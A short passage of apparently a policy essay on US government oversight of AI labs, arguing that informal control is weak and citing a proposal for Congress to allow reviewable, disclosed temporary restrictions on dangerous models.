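Informal control is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on labs reporting what they find and on officials knowing enough to ask, and a later president could abandon it without changing any law. In November 2026, the "secret" regulator VandeHei described still had no legal power to make a lab disclose an unreleased model used only for the lab's own research.

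At Harvard, Sullivan said Americans needed to hear that "we have a plan to make sure this is safe." He thought guardrails could help innovation, and that avoiding "a race to the bottom" on safety might matter more than the race with China. The government can hardly reassure Americans with a plan it will not publish. Conner wants Congress to let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the administration discloses the decision and a court can review it. A company in Anthropic's position would then know what it had to fix and could challenge the decision in court.
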